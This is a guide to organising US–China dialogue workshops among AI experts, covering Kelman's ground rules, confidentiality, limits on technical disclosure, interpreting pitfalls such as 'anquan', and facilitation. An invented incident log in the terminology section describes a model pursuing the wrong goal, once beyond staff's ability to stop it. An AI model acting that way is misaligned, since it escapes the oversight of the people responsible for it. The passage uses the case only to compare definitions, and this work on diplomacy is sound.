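Kelman told participants his ground rules when he recruited them, again in separate briefings, and once more as the workshop opened. Someone who first hears a rule at the workshop has no real chance to refuse it. Kelman and Cohen explain in *The Problem-Solving Workshop* that the rules, the setting and the agenda are all meant to get people to analyze the conflict.

The first ground rule is that nobody, including the facilitators, may tell outsiders who said what. This privacy lets participants try out an idea without having to answer for it at home. Kelman allowed no audience, no publicity and no record. He refused to tape sessions even for his own research, which is one reason outsiders have so little direct evidence of what happened in them. His graduate students could watch some workshops through a one-way mirror, but the participants knew about it, and the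 students counted as members of the third party and had to follow its rules. By that standard, a funder's representative may observe only if the participants know about it and the representative accepts the same rules.

Participants speak to each other rather than to an audience. In a public debate, people listen for weaknesses in their opponents' arguments and address their answers to voters, ministers or the public record. Kelman's privacy rule removed that audience, but an expert may still speak with her colleagues in mind, because they will later ask whether she stood firm.

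The discussion has to be analytic. Participants find out what each side needs and fears before they propose solutions, because Kelman wanted solutions that met the needs of both sides. They discuss the political obstacles in their own societies only after that, since raising them too early could discourage new ideas. Participants can get angry without breaking the rule that discussion be analytic. Kelman thought that people in a bitter conflict were bound to lose their tempers occasionally, and that an outburst could teach the other side something about what was at stake.

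He also asked participants to treat the conflict as a shared problem and not to argue over who was historically or legally right. They could still believe their cause was just. In an AI workshop under this rule, an American can believe that Chinese firms copied American models, and a Chinese engineer can believe that export controls are meant to hold his country back, while both work on how to report an accident.

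Workshop participants do not have to reach agreement. Kelman judged a workshop by whether people left with a better understanding of the other side, their own priorities and the conflict, even if they had settled nothing. He made an exception for a group that met from 1994 to 1999 to write joint papers. Knowing that their names would eventually appear in public constrained the members. A plan to end an AI dialogue with a signed statement constrains participants in the same way, so the organizers should announce it in the invitation.

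The two sides are treated as equals in the workshop. Kelman knew that Israelis and Palestinians had unequal power outside it. Participants could discuss that inequality, but they could not use it to dismiss a concern. Israelis could not ignore a Palestinian fear just because Palestinians were weaker, and Palestinians could not ignore an Israeli fear just because they considered Israelis the oppressors. Likewise, an American expert cannot dismiss a Chinese worry just because Chinese models are behind.

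The facilitators guide the discussion without deciding anything. In Kelman's version, they take no positions, offer no proposals and do not rule on disputed facts, which helps participants who distrust each other to trust the facilitators. Staying neutral is difficult when a facilitator knows that a claim about a model is false, but she can ask the speaker for the evidence and invite another expert to comment on it.

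### What the Chatham House Rule permits

Many organizers cover confidentiality by writing that "the Chatham House Rule applies", a rule named after a London institute for international affairs. Under the rule, "participants are free to use the information received", but they may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speakers or anyone else who took part. RFF's *Chatham House Rule*, a guide to events at an American research institute, explains that confidentiality covers who was present but not what they said.

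*The Chatham House Rule*, from the Estonian defense institute ICDS, gives a stricter version of the rule that also bars participants from disclosing that the information came from the meeting. The table shows the difference.

| A participant says afterwards | Chatham House's wording | Stricter wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Some experts think 24 hours is too short for an incident report." | Permitted | Permitted |
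| "At a workshop last week, someone argued that 24 hours is too short." | Permitted | Forbidden |
| "A professor from Tsinghua argued that 24 hours is too short." | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| "Dr. Lin was there, but I won't repeat what she said." | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Participants who have met different versions will assume different things, so the organizers should print the full text they intend to use.

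Neither version keeps the substance secret. A participant can describe an argument to a journalist or a minister as long as she hides its source, so a group that wants the substance kept private needs another rule. Hiding the source can also be hard in a small meeting. If only one of 16 experts works on biological weapons, attributing an argument to "a biosecurity specialist" identifies that expert. Chatham House's *Code of conduct* requires members and non-members to observe the Rule, but a workshop elsewhere has no such code unless its organizers write one.

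### Whether to name the participants

The Chatham House Rule stops participants from naming each other, so the organizers need everyone's consent to an exception before they publish the guest list. If they want to keep the meeting itself secret, they need a further rule, because the Chatham House Rule does not forbid anyone from saying that the meeting took place.

Keeping participants' names secret allows some people to come who otherwise could not, and it protects the rest from being linked with a controversial participant. Publishing the names gives participants credit for working on safety and may make them more influential. Guest and colleagues think the best choice varies from case to case, and suggest naming only some participants while saying publicly that others attended. They think hiding the names from governments is neither possible nor desirable.

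Paul Berg, the main organizer of the 1975 Asilomar conference on the safety of genetic engineering, thought that inviting journalists had kept the conference from looking like a secret meeting that imposed its conclusions on everyone else. But the Asilomar participants were writing safety guidelines for a whole field, so they needed outsiders to accept the result. A workshop between adversaries depends mostly on participants thinking aloud, which few will do in front of reporters.

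The need for secrecy can also change with time. In the issue that Wessells and colleagues edited, Kelman recalls that attending his early workshops carried political and sometimes legal or physical risks. Later, most participants did not mind people knowing they had attended, but they still needed protection for what they said. Secrecy can even be a legal problem. In 1989, Kelman held a symposium with an official of the Palestine Liberation Organization in public, though off the record, to comply with an Israeli law on such meetings.

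For a US–China meeting on AI, the organizers can reasonably announce the event, its subject and its funders, and name the participants who consent. They should ask each person privately, since it is awkward to be the only one in a delegation who refuses.

### Limits on technical disclosure

Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, distinguish two ways an AI engineer can give away information that a rival could use. The first, proliferation, is sharing knowledge that helps the other country build systems with offensive or military uses. The second, unintended capabilities disclosure, is revealing how capable the engineer's own country's systems are when its government wants to keep that secret.

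Participants can easily reveal capabilities by accident. If an engineer mentions that her laboratory has started testing whether a model can help design a pathogen, listeners may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the model is close to doing so. Even naming cyberattacks as her main worry could suggest that she has seen something new. Discussing safety methods can also help a rival. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, makes it both easier to control and more useful.

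Guest and Williams recommend topics that avoid most of this, such as lessons from regulation, published research on deceptive models, detecting unusual behavior, and the safety of interacting AI systems. Their list dates from May 2024, so a technical adviser should check it before each meeting. Work on interacting systems, for instance, has more commercial value now that companies sell products made of many cooperating agents.

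A rule against sharing "sensitive information" makes each participant guess what the other country's authorities consider sensitive. It is clearer to name categories:

- the design of unreleased models and the results of tests on them;
- unpublished training methods and data;
- computing resources that a company or government has not made public;
- the security around a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned.

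A rule that limits participants to published cases may exclude the most instructive failure. They can use invented cases instead, but a very detailed one may be a disguised real case.

Guest and colleagues doubt that dialogues leak much information. A researcher who wants to share an idea can publish it, and one who wants to keep it secret will be careful around foreign rivals. If they are right, the rule matters mostly because it persuades employers to let people attend. It may also help an engineer who comes under suspicion at home, since she can show that the meeting had written limits.

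The facilitator may not notice when a speaker strays into sensitive material, so each delegation can appoint a technical monitor who may stop anyone from either side. Monitors should use an agreed phrase and give no reason, because saying "We can't discuss that training method" reveals that the method is important. They should also interrupt early and fairly often, so that a single interruption reveals little.

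### A rule sheet for 16 experts

In an invented example, seven Americans, seven Chinese and two Indians meet in Singapore for two days to discuss which AI incidents, if any, laboratories should report across borders. A meeting at a Chinese university would take longer to arrange, because the host must submit names months ahead.

| Time before the meeting | Step |
|---|---|
| 18 weeks | The organizers try out the question on two experts from each country. |
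| 16 to 12 weeks | Two facilitators interview 24 candidates separately, for 45 minutes each. |
| 11 weeks | The organizers choose 16 people and send them the draft rules with the invitation. |
| 9 to 7 weeks | The facilitators interview the 16 again, for 45 minutes each, about the rules and their employers' limits. |
| 5 weeks | The facilitators send out the revised rules in English and Chinese and explain the changes. |
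| 3 weeks | Participants accept the rules in writing. Lawyers and the technical monitors check the agenda. |
| 1 day | The facilitators brief the American and Chinese delegations separately, for four hours each. |

The interviews take 30 hours and the briefings eight, nearly four times as long as the ten hours of discussion they prepare for. The sheet itself fits on a page:

1. You may use what you learn here. You may not reveal who said it, who else attended or where they work, or give details that identify them. Nobody records the sessions.
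2. If you have to report on this meeting to an employer or a government, tell the group before it begins.
3. The organizers will announce the meeting and its subject afterwards. They will name only the people who agree in writing.
4. Speak for yourself, and speak to the people in the room.
5. On the first day, explain the problem as you see it. Keep proposals for the second day.
6. Treat the problem as a shared one. Do not try to settle who caused it.
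7. You do not have to agree with anyone, and nobody will ask you to sign anything.
8. Give every concern a serious hearing, whatever the speaker's rank or country.
9. The facilitators run the discussion. They do not take sides or decide what the group concludes.
10. Discuss published work and invented cases. Do not describe or ask about unreleased models, unpublished training methods or data, undisclosed computing resources, or security measures. Either technical monitor may stop a speaker by saying "next point".

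Participants are most likely to dispute rules 2, 3 and 10. Some Americans will want rule 2 to read "Nobody may report on this meeting to a government." That wording would exclude anyone whose host or employer requires a report, unless they were willing to lie. Under the wording on the sheet, they can attend, and everyone else knows in advance that some participants may have to report to a government.

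Individual consent in rule 3 can satisfy both a professor who wants a public list so that she gets credit for attending and an engineer whose company wants no publicity. The words "or ask about" matter in rule 10 because an engineer who would never volunteer a secret may still reveal one when a friendly colleague asks how long the training took.

*Building Key Agreements* (2018), a handout from the University of California's agriculture and natural resources division, describes a simple way to handle such disputes. Somebody proposes a rule, and the group makes sure everyone understands it, then refines or accepts it. If people can't agree on the whole rule, they start with the part they can support. Everyone might immediately accept the ban on discussing security measures, for example, but need another week to settle the one on discussing computing resources.

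Kelman briefed each side separately for four to five hours, long enough for members of a delegation to disagree with each other without the other side watching. The facilitators can also explain how little control some participants have over their employers. Guest and colleagues point out that trust suffers when an organization acts against the views its employee expressed at a dialogue. The facilitators should tell both delegations the same things, since the delegations will compare what they heard.

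### The first breach

Most first breaches of the ground rules are mistakes, and the facilitator should treat them that way. UC ANR advises groups to refer back to their written agreements when a discussion becomes tense. Participants can more easily accept a correction based on rules they have signed than one based on a stranger's judgment.

| Rule | How it fails | What the facilitator does first |
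|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Someone posts a photograph of the group at dinner. | Asks for its removal, then tells everyone in it. |
| Speaking to each other | A retired general delivers a speech meant for his embassy. | Asks whose point he is answering and lets that person reply. |
| Analysis before solutions | An expert produces a draft treaty in the first hour. | Writes its title on the board for day two and asks what problem it would solve. |
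| Shared problem | An argument about chip controls takes over a session. | Notes the grievance and asks how it would affect incident reports. |
| No duty to agree | An organizer passes around a statement at lunch. | Has the organizer withdraw it and reminds the group of rule 7. |
| Equal standing | A famous scientist interrupts a junior engineer. | Gives the engineer the floor again. |
| Facilitators do not decide | A facilitator starts arguing for her own view. | Hands the chair to her colleague for the rest of the session. |
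| Technical limits | A speaker begins to describe an unreleased model. | Moves on as soon as a monitor says "next point", and allows no follow-up questions. |

The facilitator has to enforce the rules as firmly against important guests as against junior ones. If she corrects a junior engineer but lets a famous scientist carry on, the other participants will conclude that rank decides who has to obey. After a second breach, she should speak to the person privately during the break. After a third, she can ask him to leave or, if that would cause a diplomatic incident, drop him from the next guest list.

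Once a participant's name has leaked, nobody can take it back. The facilitator should tell that participant before telling the group, and ask what he needs. He may want the organizers to confirm that he attended as a private individual, or to say nothing at all. He knows better than they do how his employer and government will react.

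## Using interpreters and bilingual facilitators

Even when ground rules give every expert equal standing, those who have to argue in a second language will find it harder to use that standing. Organizers of a US–China meeting should therefore settle the language arrangements before they finish the invitation list. Guest and colleagues warn that choosing participants for their fluent English would exclude some promising people, even though they think AI experts in China often know English well.

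### Four language arrangements

Besides holding the workshop only in English, organizers have three options. In consecutive interpreting, the speaker pauses every minute or two while an interpreter, working from notes, repeats the passage in the other language. In simultaneous interpreting, interpreters in a booth translate while the speaker is talking, and listeners hear them through headphones a few seconds later. Participants can also each speak their own language without an interpreter, as long as everyone understands the other language.

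Suppose 12 people share a 90-minute session equally. With simultaneous interpreting, each can speak for 7.5 minutes. With consecutive interpreting, everything is said twice, so each has only 3.75 minutes. If the interpreter condenses every passage to three quarters of its length, each speaker gets 90 ÷ (12 × 1.75), or about 4.3 minutes, but most listeners can't tell what was left out.

| Arrangement | Minutes each | Pace | Candour | Who speaks |
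|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 7.5 | Fast, and tiring for half the room by mid-afternoon | No outsiders are present, but people fall back on phrases they have prepared. | Mostly native speakers and people who studied abroad |
| Consecutive | About 3.75 | Slow, with time to think | Interpreters hear everything, and speakers grow careful between passages. | Anyone, in a few long turns. Quick exchanges die out. |
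| Simultaneous | 7.5 | Nearly normal | People soon forget the booth, though some will distrust the microphones. | Anyone, but those without headphones reply first. |
| Own language, passive understanding | 7.5 | Normal | Speakers can be exact, and no interpreter is listening. | Anyone who can follow both languages. Others hide what they missed. |

A senior person can also lose some dignity by speaking a foreign language. In *Diplomatic interpreters and direct communication*, the legal scholar Jerome Cohen recalls that Edwin Reischauer, a Harvard expert on Japan who became US ambassador there in 1961, usually had a professor interpret for him on formal public occasions. Reischauer believed that any mistake in his Japanese would make his audience respect him less. Cohen told him that he undervalued speaking directly. For the same reason as Reischauer, a laboratory director from Beijing might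 leave the talking in an English-only workshop to a younger colleague with an American doctorate.

Two groups can rarely each speak their own language without interpreting, because few American engineers can follow a technical argument in Chinese. It may still be useful to interpret in one direction only, with the Chinese participants speaking Chinese, followed by consecutive interpreting into English, and the Americans speaking English without interpreting. Interpreting doubles the time each Chinese speaker needs, so with six people on each side, a 90-minute session gives everyone five minutes to speak. A Chinese participant who can't follow the English may not admit it, so an interpreter should sit beside anyone who wants a whispered version.

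Simultaneous interpreting is best for the main sessions of most technical workshops, because consecutive interpreting halves the speaking time, which does more harm than the inconvenience of a booth. Consecutive interpreting is better when the group is settling exact wording, since everyone who knows both languages can hear the interpreter's version and correct it.

### Why interpreters of technical talk make mistakes

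An interpreter has to listen, choose words and speak at nearly the same time, and in a technical discussion she can't rely on common sense to fill the gaps. If she doesn't know the field, she may translate a model's "weights" with the Chinese word for physical weight, so Guest and colleagues recommend looking for people who know machine learning as well as both languages.

Numbers cause trouble even for interpreters who know the subject. English counts large numbers in thousands and millions, while Chinese counts them in units of ten thousand (*wan*) and a hundred million (*yi*). An interpreter who hears "250 million" has to say "2.5 *yi*" while the speaker is already on the next figure, and can easily make the number ten times too large or too small. Chinese verbs also don't change for tense, so a short remark about testing models may mean that a laboratory tests them routinely or that it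 tested them once, and the interpreter has to guess from the context.

The facilitator usually notices interpreting errors when a reply doesn't fit the question, or when two minutes of Chinese become one sentence of English. People who understand both languages may also look up while the rest keep taking notes. The most dangerous errors give no such signs, because the wrong word still makes sense.

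### Anquan and other treacherous words

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, an interpreter using the ordinary word would have given the old and new names identically. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, uses the renaming to show that English speakers treat the two ideas as different. In a rough distinction he borrows from other researchers, safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, while security concerns the harm that people or things around the system may do to it.

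Suppose an American proposes that laboratories report "safety incidents" to the other country within a day. The interpreter says *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security, and a Chinese engineer refuses because she thinks of stolen models and vulnerabilities in her company's servers. The American concludes that Chinese laboratories want to hide their accidents, although the engineer might have agreed to report accidents alone. The word can also create false agreement if both sides promise *anquan* but mean different things.

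Zhao wants Chinese engineers to use *anquan* only for safety and *anbao*, a word that suggests guards and protection, for security. He concedes that Chinese laws and technical standards already use *anquan* for both and that *anbao* doesn't sound like a computing term. He also advises giving the English term in brackets, which is easier to adapt to speech because an unfamiliar word may confuse people during a discussion. The speaker can say *anquan* and add "safety" or "security" in English.

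English versions of Chinese documents sometimes use both "safety" and "security". One example is a Chinese industry pledge on "AI safety and security", which some Western readers took as a sign of consensus. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) cautions that the search for common ground shouldn't hide how differently China views AI.

"Loss of control" is harder to interpret than it looks, because the American and Chinese experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue define it differently. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), which its American experts have since extended, defines it as humans being unable to direct or oversee an AI system. The Chinese experts' entry, in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), also covers a system that fails to operate as people intended, even if they can still oversee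 it. It also includes terrorists learning from a model how to make weapons, which most Americans would call misuse.

In an invented incident log, a laboratory records nine cases in which a model pursued the wrong goal and staff stopped it immediately, one in which they could not stop it, and two in which extremists got weapons information from it. An American asked how many times the laboratory lost control would probably say once, but the count under the Chinese entry is twelve.

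The Chinese document also contains a clear translation error. Its Chinese text warns of what will happen if nobody manages the weapons knowledge in AI models effectively, but the English version has "without insufficient management", which reverses the meaning. Most readers will work out what the writer meant, but a listener who hears the phrase once, in fast speech, may not.

Nuclear specialists have had the same trouble for longer. In *How to Avoid Misunderstanding Chinese Nuclear Weapons Policy*, Gregory Kulacki (2024) describes a colleague who heard that China would accelerate its "strategic deterrent capabilities" and took this to mean nuclear weapons. Americans often use "strategic" that way, but Chinese military writers also apply it to conventional missiles, cyber weapons and AI. *A Preliminary Discussion of Chinese Translations of "Nuclear Failsafe"* (Zhu, 2025) lists at least 17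 Chinese versions of that term, which refers to measures against the unauthorized, inadvertent or mistaken use of nuclear weapons. The most literal version uses a word for mechanical breakdown, which leaves out human error and bad policy.

### What a shared glossary can do

According to Brookings (2025), members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue realized early on that the lack of shared definitions kept them from understanding each other precisely. They chose to write parallel glossaries, one for each side. Neither team had to accept the other's meanings, and readers can see where the two differ. The work is slow. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) reports that at a session in Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms and each defined nine of them.

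An earlier group of American and Chinese scientists took two years to produce a glossary of about 1,000 nuclear terms. Most entries simply pair an English term with a Chinese one, but "nuclear weapon" needed four definitions. Physics Today's *US, China settle on nuclear terms* (2009) recounts a dispute over "assassin's mace", an American label for a supposed Chinese plan to beat a stronger enemy with a sudden technological blow. The Chinese side dismissed the term as American jargon until someone pointed out that former president Jiang Zemin had used it in a speech.

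The US National Academies, which co-sponsored the project, credit it with leading to an official glossary that five nuclear-armed governments presented in 2015. This is a sponsor's account, but it is plausible because the governments were doing the same job for the same reason. A two-day workshop can't attempt anything on this scale, but it can borrow existing definitions and spend its time on the few terms its own question depends on.

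### How neutral interpreters are

Professional interpreters usually aim to pass on what a speaker said without adding or removing anything, but researchers find that interpreters do more than relay speech.

The most relevant evidence comes from *Interpreter Ideology* (Gao and Munday, 2023), a study of simultaneous interpreting between English and Chinese at the World Economic Forum's 2016 annual meeting in China. It examined praise and criticism, sorted by whether it concerned "us" or "them". Overall, the interpreters favored China. They left out or toned down negative and sensitive remarks about it, strengthened positive ones, and made negative remarks in other countries' talk sound harsher. Interpreters also drop words when they are short of time, but that alone would not explain why the changes favored one country.

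*Conference interpreting as a 'variational node' in intercultural communication*, by Gao and Wang, reports a similar finding about discussions of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of building infrastructure abroad. The interpreters changed the positions speakers seemed to hold, which influenced how the media reported the discussions. A participant who briefs a ministry after a private workshop may likewise be quoting the interpreter.

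A big public forum probably puts more pressure on interpreters than a closed meeting of 16 experts, so the bias in a workshop may be smaller, but even a small bias could mislead people. An American who criticizes a Chinese laboratory's tests may think the Chinese delegation took the criticism calmly, when the delegation heard only a mild suggestion.

Some people who study peace talks want interpreters to do more than translate. *Interpreting conflict mediation in Kosovo and Macedonia* draws on a survey of interpreters and mediators about how neutral others expect interpreters to be and how neutral they seem. It takes up Touval's argument that biased mediators are often effective, and concludes that interpreters should be sensitive to emotions and help the mediator create trust. The survey can show what interpreters and mediators believe about their work, but not whether the parties trusted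 them more as a result. In a technical workshop, an interpreter who quietly smooths over a quarrel may remove the disagreement that the experts came to examine. It is better for the interpreter to tell the facilitator that a remark will offend, then translate it as the speaker made it.

Interpreters in diplomacy may openly belong to one side. *Israeli-Palestinian negotiations through the eyes of US presidential interpreter Gamal Helal*, an interview, notes that Helal was also a senior adviser and a member of President Clinton's negotiating team. He understood the subject far better than a hired interpreter would, but a Palestinian who spoke through him was also speaking to an American official. Cohen objects to President Nixon's reliance on Chinese interpreters for his most important talks in Beijing in 1972, which favored the Chinese side. The State Department had trained an excellent interpreter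 of its own, and if Nixon had used him as well, each side's interpreter could have checked the other's work.

None of this research concerns AI dialogues, but it supports the modest precaution of having two interpreters with different employers listen to each other.

### What a bilingual facilitator adds

A facilitator who knows both languages hears both the speaker's words and the interpreter's translation. In the quarrel over incident reports, she would notice that the American said "safety" and the Chinese engineer replied about break-ins. She could then ask the engineer, in both languages, "Would you report an accident that involved no attacker?" Without her, the group might spend an hour arguing over a disagreement that doesn't exist, which is a common cause of deadlock.

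A bilingual facilitator can also check the group's conclusions. At the end of a session she sums up in Chinese, and an interpreter who has not seen her English notes translates the summary back into English. If "laboratories could report" comes back as "laboratories should report", the group can decide which it meant while the speakers are still in the room. Any written statement in two languages needs the same check.

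A bilingual facilitator faces problems that a monolingual one doesn't. If she grew up in China and works in California, the Chinese and American delegations may each suspect that she belongs to the other, and Americans who see her chatting in Chinese over coffee will wonder what they are missing. She should say everything to the group in both languages. She will also understand what people whisper to their colleagues, so she should warn both delegations beforehand and keep what she overhears to herself.

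Filtering by a bilingual facilitator is hard to detect. She decides which mistranslations to interrupt for, and she may be more likely to correct one when it weakens an argument she likes. The interpreters and participants therefore need the same right to stop the discussion and correct a word.

Organizers short of money may ask a bilingual facilitator to interpret as well, which is a mistake. While she is writing down a speaker's figures, she can't see that a quiet engineer has twice tried to speak, and nobody else can check her translation. The interpreting researcher Kayoko Takeda warns that poor interpreting can make a conflict harder to resolve. If an interpreter falls ill, the facilitator can interpret for the afternoon, but a colleague should then chair.

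### Briefing the interpreters

For a two-day workshop like the one in Singapore, the facilitator can prepare the interpreters in five steps.

1. Six weeks ahead, each side engages one interpreter and tells the other side who else employs that person. With simultaneous interpreting the two share a booth and swap every 20 to 30 minutes, and the one who is resting writes down numbers and listens for errors. Long days require a second pair. With consecutive interpreting, each interprets for her own side's speakers while the other listens.
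2. Three weeks ahead, the interpreters receive the papers, slides, agenda and names. Anyone who plans to read from a text sends it in, because people read faster than they talk.
3. Two weeks ahead, they receive a list of about 40 terms, and one engineer from each country goes through it with them by telephone.
4. On the day before, they practice the signals with the facilitator. A raised yellow card means "please repeat", and the speaker repeats the last sentence without any comment from the chair. They also learn that "next point" is the technical monitors' phrase for stopping a speaker, so that they stop too.
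5. Before the first session, they sign the participants' rule sheet, including the duty to disclose any report they must make to an employer or government. They record nothing and destroy their notes in front of both organizers at the end. The ban on recording has to cover translation apps on participants' phones, which may send what they pick up to a company's servers.

The term list should tell speakers what to add as well as how to translate each word.

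| English | Usual Chinese | What the speaker adds |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, security | *anquan* | Whether the danger is an accident or an attacker |
| Loss of control | *shikong* | Whether staff could still stop the system |
| Failsafe | *guzhang anquan* | Whether a machine, a person or a policy failed |
| Strategic | *zhanlüe* | Which weapon or system |

Participants need the list as much as the interpreters do. An American who has read it will say "an accident with no attacker involved" without being asked, so the interpreter won't have to guess the meaning.

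## Keeping the discussion analytic

Experts who understand each other perfectly well can still spend two days trading accusations. Kelman's rule that the discussion be analytic requires them to explain why each side acts as it does before they judge it or bargain with it. They can do this without excusing anything, just as an engineer can work out why a rival laboratory skipped a safety test and still think it should have run the test.

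An invented exchange shows the difference. A Chinese company has published the weights of a new model three weeks after training ended, before any outside group has tested it. An American expert and a Chinese expert are discussing the release.

In an accusatory version, the American says that no responsible laboratory would behave like that. The Chinese expert answers that American companies publish nothing, ask the world to trust them and call this safety. Each already knew that the other was angry, and neither learns anything more from the exchange.

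In a bargaining version of the discussion, the American expert proposes 90 days of testing before any release. The Chinese expert offers 30 if American companies share the questions they use in their tests. They settle on 45. Neither has found out whether 45 days is long enough to discover a dangerous flaw, or what the delay would cost the company.

In an analytic version, the American asks what the company would lose by waiting. The Chinese expert explains that developers abroad build on whichever free model arrives first, so a month's delay could lose the company most of its users, and that nobody at the company is paid to argue for waiting. The American then explains that her own side keeps its weights secret because a company can't recall them once they are out and because they are what it sells, though her colleagues usually mention only the first reason. The two experts now have a question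 neither brought to the meeting, whether outsiders could start testing a model before its training ends.

*A Critical Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Techniques* (Du Pisani, 1988) quotes Anthony de Reuck, a colleague of Burton's in London, who described this change as one of roles. Participants arrive as "combatant representatives". The organizers offer them the role of conflict analyst, and later that of "cooperative representative", who still speaks for one side but works with the other. Participants can return to the analyst's role whenever cooperation becomes too stressful. Burton made the analyst's role easier to accept by presenting his workshop as a research project, since people helping with a study have a respectable reason to explain themselves. This works only if the organizers really want to do the research.

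Even scientists may need help keeping the discussion analytic. Guest and colleagues expect technical questions to encourage cooperation, because they have clear right answers more often than political questions do. But an engineer can analyze a neural network carefully and still dismiss the other country's laboratories as reckless instead of explaining their decisions. Guest and colleagues also suggest asking participants to set aside broader disagreements between the two countries, though they admit this is a difficult trade-off. If a laboratory skipped a test because export controls had left it short of chips, nobody can explain the decision without mentioning the controls. The facilitator can let people discuss the controls as a cause and postpone the argument about whether they are fair.

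### Three kinds of intervention

Kelman and Cohen divide the third party's contributions into theoretical inputs, content observations and process observations. Theoretical inputs are general ideas about how conflicts work. Content observations are comments on what participants have said, and process observations are comments on how they treat each other as they talk.

Theory helps most in the first session, before people have committed themselves to positions in front of their colleagues, and again after a quarrel, when they need some distance. A facilitator might explain in five minutes that people tend to blame a rival's bad conduct on character and their own on circumstances, then ask each delegation to name two things its own laboratories do that the other side might misread. But a theory can also assume a conclusion that the experts dispute. In the prisoner's dilemma, a standard model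 in game theory, two players who each pursue their own advantage both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. An expert who thinks his country should simply win the competition in AI will notice that the facilitator has chosen a model in which his position is mistaken.

The facilitator can make a content observation only after several people have spoken. In the discussion of model weights, she might remark that everyone has described testing as a delay, and ask whether a test has ever led anyone's laboratory to change a model. She may hear agreement that isn't there because she hopes for it. Three experts may all say that careless releases worry them, when one is thinking of biological weapons, another of lawsuits and the third of his company's reputation. If she announces that they share a concern, two of them may be too polite to correct her. She should offer the observation as a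 question and drop it if they reject it.

Process observations need the most trust, so a facilitator should rarely make one before the first afternoon. When she does, it should be soon after the event, while people still remember it. For example, she might notice that whenever somebody admits a failure, a person across the table writes it down and the next speaker gives a shorter answer. She could describe this without naming anyone and ask whether laboratories in the two countries treat each other the same way. Such a remark can help participants see a small version of their dispute in their own behavior, but it can also embarrass someone who was writing unrelated notes. A facilitator also has to be careful about drawing conclusions from silences in an interpreted meeting, because a pause that looks hostile may only be the interpreter catching up.

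In his model of third-party consultation, Ronald Fisher divided the same work by purpose into four functions: keeping both sides motivated to work on the problem, improving communication between them, helping them diagnose the conflict, and regulating the interaction. The remark about note-taking might both improve communication and help with the diagnosis. Calling a break, or giving the floor to an engineer who has twice tried to speak, regulates the interaction, but Kelman and Cohen's division doesn't cover it because it isn't an observation. Fisher's division is less useful than theirs to a facilitator who knows what the group needs and is wondering what to say.

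A facilitator can use both schemes by asking first what the group lacks and then which kind of remark would supply it. Two engineers who already understand each other but see no point in continuing will not benefit from another talk about misperception. They need a reason to continue, such as a decision that their governments will soon make with or without their advice. The facilitator cannot predict from either scheme which remark will work. In his own 1983 review of the field, *Third Party Consultation as a Method of Intergroup Conflict Resolution*, Fisher judged the theory behind the method rudimentary.

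### Why experts resent a change of level

A facilitator who comments on how people behave can easily end up discussing their personalities. Rouhana's three levels of interaction (within a person, between people and between groups) can help the facilitator notice when this happens. Suppose a Chinese engineer says angrily that whenever his company publishes a good result, Americans call it theft. The facilitator could respond at any of these levels.

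| Level | The facilitator's question | What the group would discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Within the person | "What was it like for you to read those accusations?" | The engineer's hurt pride and his anxiety about his work |
| Between persons | "When your American colleague smiled just now, what did you think she meant?" | Misreadings and stereotypes among the people present |
| Between groups | "What do Chinese laboratories expect to happen when they publish a strong result?" | Why laboratories publish or hold back, and how each country reads the other's choice |

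All three questions are reasonable in the right setting, but an engineer who came to discuss policy may feel that the first treats a political complaint as a personal symptom. He would also have to answer it in front of foreign rivals and perhaps his own superior, who may remember the answer for years. The second question is less intimate, but it makes an American's smile the subject of the meeting.

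Rouhana reports that participants who expect political analysis may dislike "psychological interventions" and even think the third party has broken the ground rules by making them. He and a colleague, Korper, therefore argued that the contract between the third party and the participants should specify the level of analysis, so that participants know what kind of discussion they are agreeing to. In an AI workshop, the facilitator can explain the level of analysis in the preparatory interviews.

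A facilitator can keep the discussion at the level of groups and still pay attention to individuals. Rouhana allows some attention to stereotypes and hurtful language when it helps participants analyze the conflict between their societies. When the engineer gets angry, the facilitator can acknowledge that the accusation is serious before asking about laboratories. She does eventually have to return to the laboratories, because even if two engineers leave as friends, their companies will still face the same export controls and pressure to release early.

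### The dispute over the Stirling workshop

In August 1972, Leonard Doob, a Yale psychologist, and his colleague William Foltz, a political scientist, held a ten-day workshop at Stirling University in Scotland for 56 people from Belfast. The workshop led to a public argument about how far facilitators may go in studying the participants. Northern Ireland was in a violent conflict between Protestants who wanted it to stay British and Catholics who wanted a united Ireland. The participants came from both communities, and most were local leaders in neighborhood groups, trade unions or churches. According to du Pisani, the organizers mainly wanted the participants to analyze the conflict rather than resolve it.

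For the first five days the organizers used a version of the Tavistock method, a form of training in which people learn about groups by studying the behavior of their own. Small groups met with no other agenda. The consultants who ran the sessions gave no directions, never addressed anyone individually, and spoke only to interpret what a group was doing. Kelman and Cohen call such interpretations process observations.

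The last four days followed the methods of the National Training Laboratories, an American center for group training. Participants acted out roles, played a game about the struggle between rich and poor, and planned projects for Belfast, such as a playground for children of both religions. The schedule had five 90-minute sessions a day, and bad news kept arriving from home.

Two years later, four critics based in Belfast attacked the workshop in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. In *The Destructive Application of Group Techniques To a Conflict*, Boehringer, Bayley and colleagues (1974) argued that its goals were ill-defined and contradictory, making it ineffective by its own standards and harmful to many participants. According to du Pisani, they argued that the organizers could not both teach people how groups and organizations work and give them greater self-knowledge. Critics also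 objected to using experimental techniques in such a conflict and to foreigners running the workshop.

The organizers and consultants replied in the same issue. In *Rationale, Research, and Role Relations in the Stirling Workshop*, Alevy, Bunker and colleagues (1974) thought that differences in role and commitment partly explained why they and their critics reached such different verdicts. According to Du Pisani, Doob's team also answered that thousands of people had been through this kind of training, that the consultants had experience with both methods, that as Americans they were neither Catholic nor Protestant, and that nobody in Belfast was attempting anything similar. The team added that the only position on Northern Ireland that would escape all criticism was to do nothing.

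Some of these answers are weaker than others. A difference in role explains the organizers' satisfaction at least as well as the critics' hostility. Du Pisani also points out that none of the consultants had used the two methods together in such a destructive conflict.

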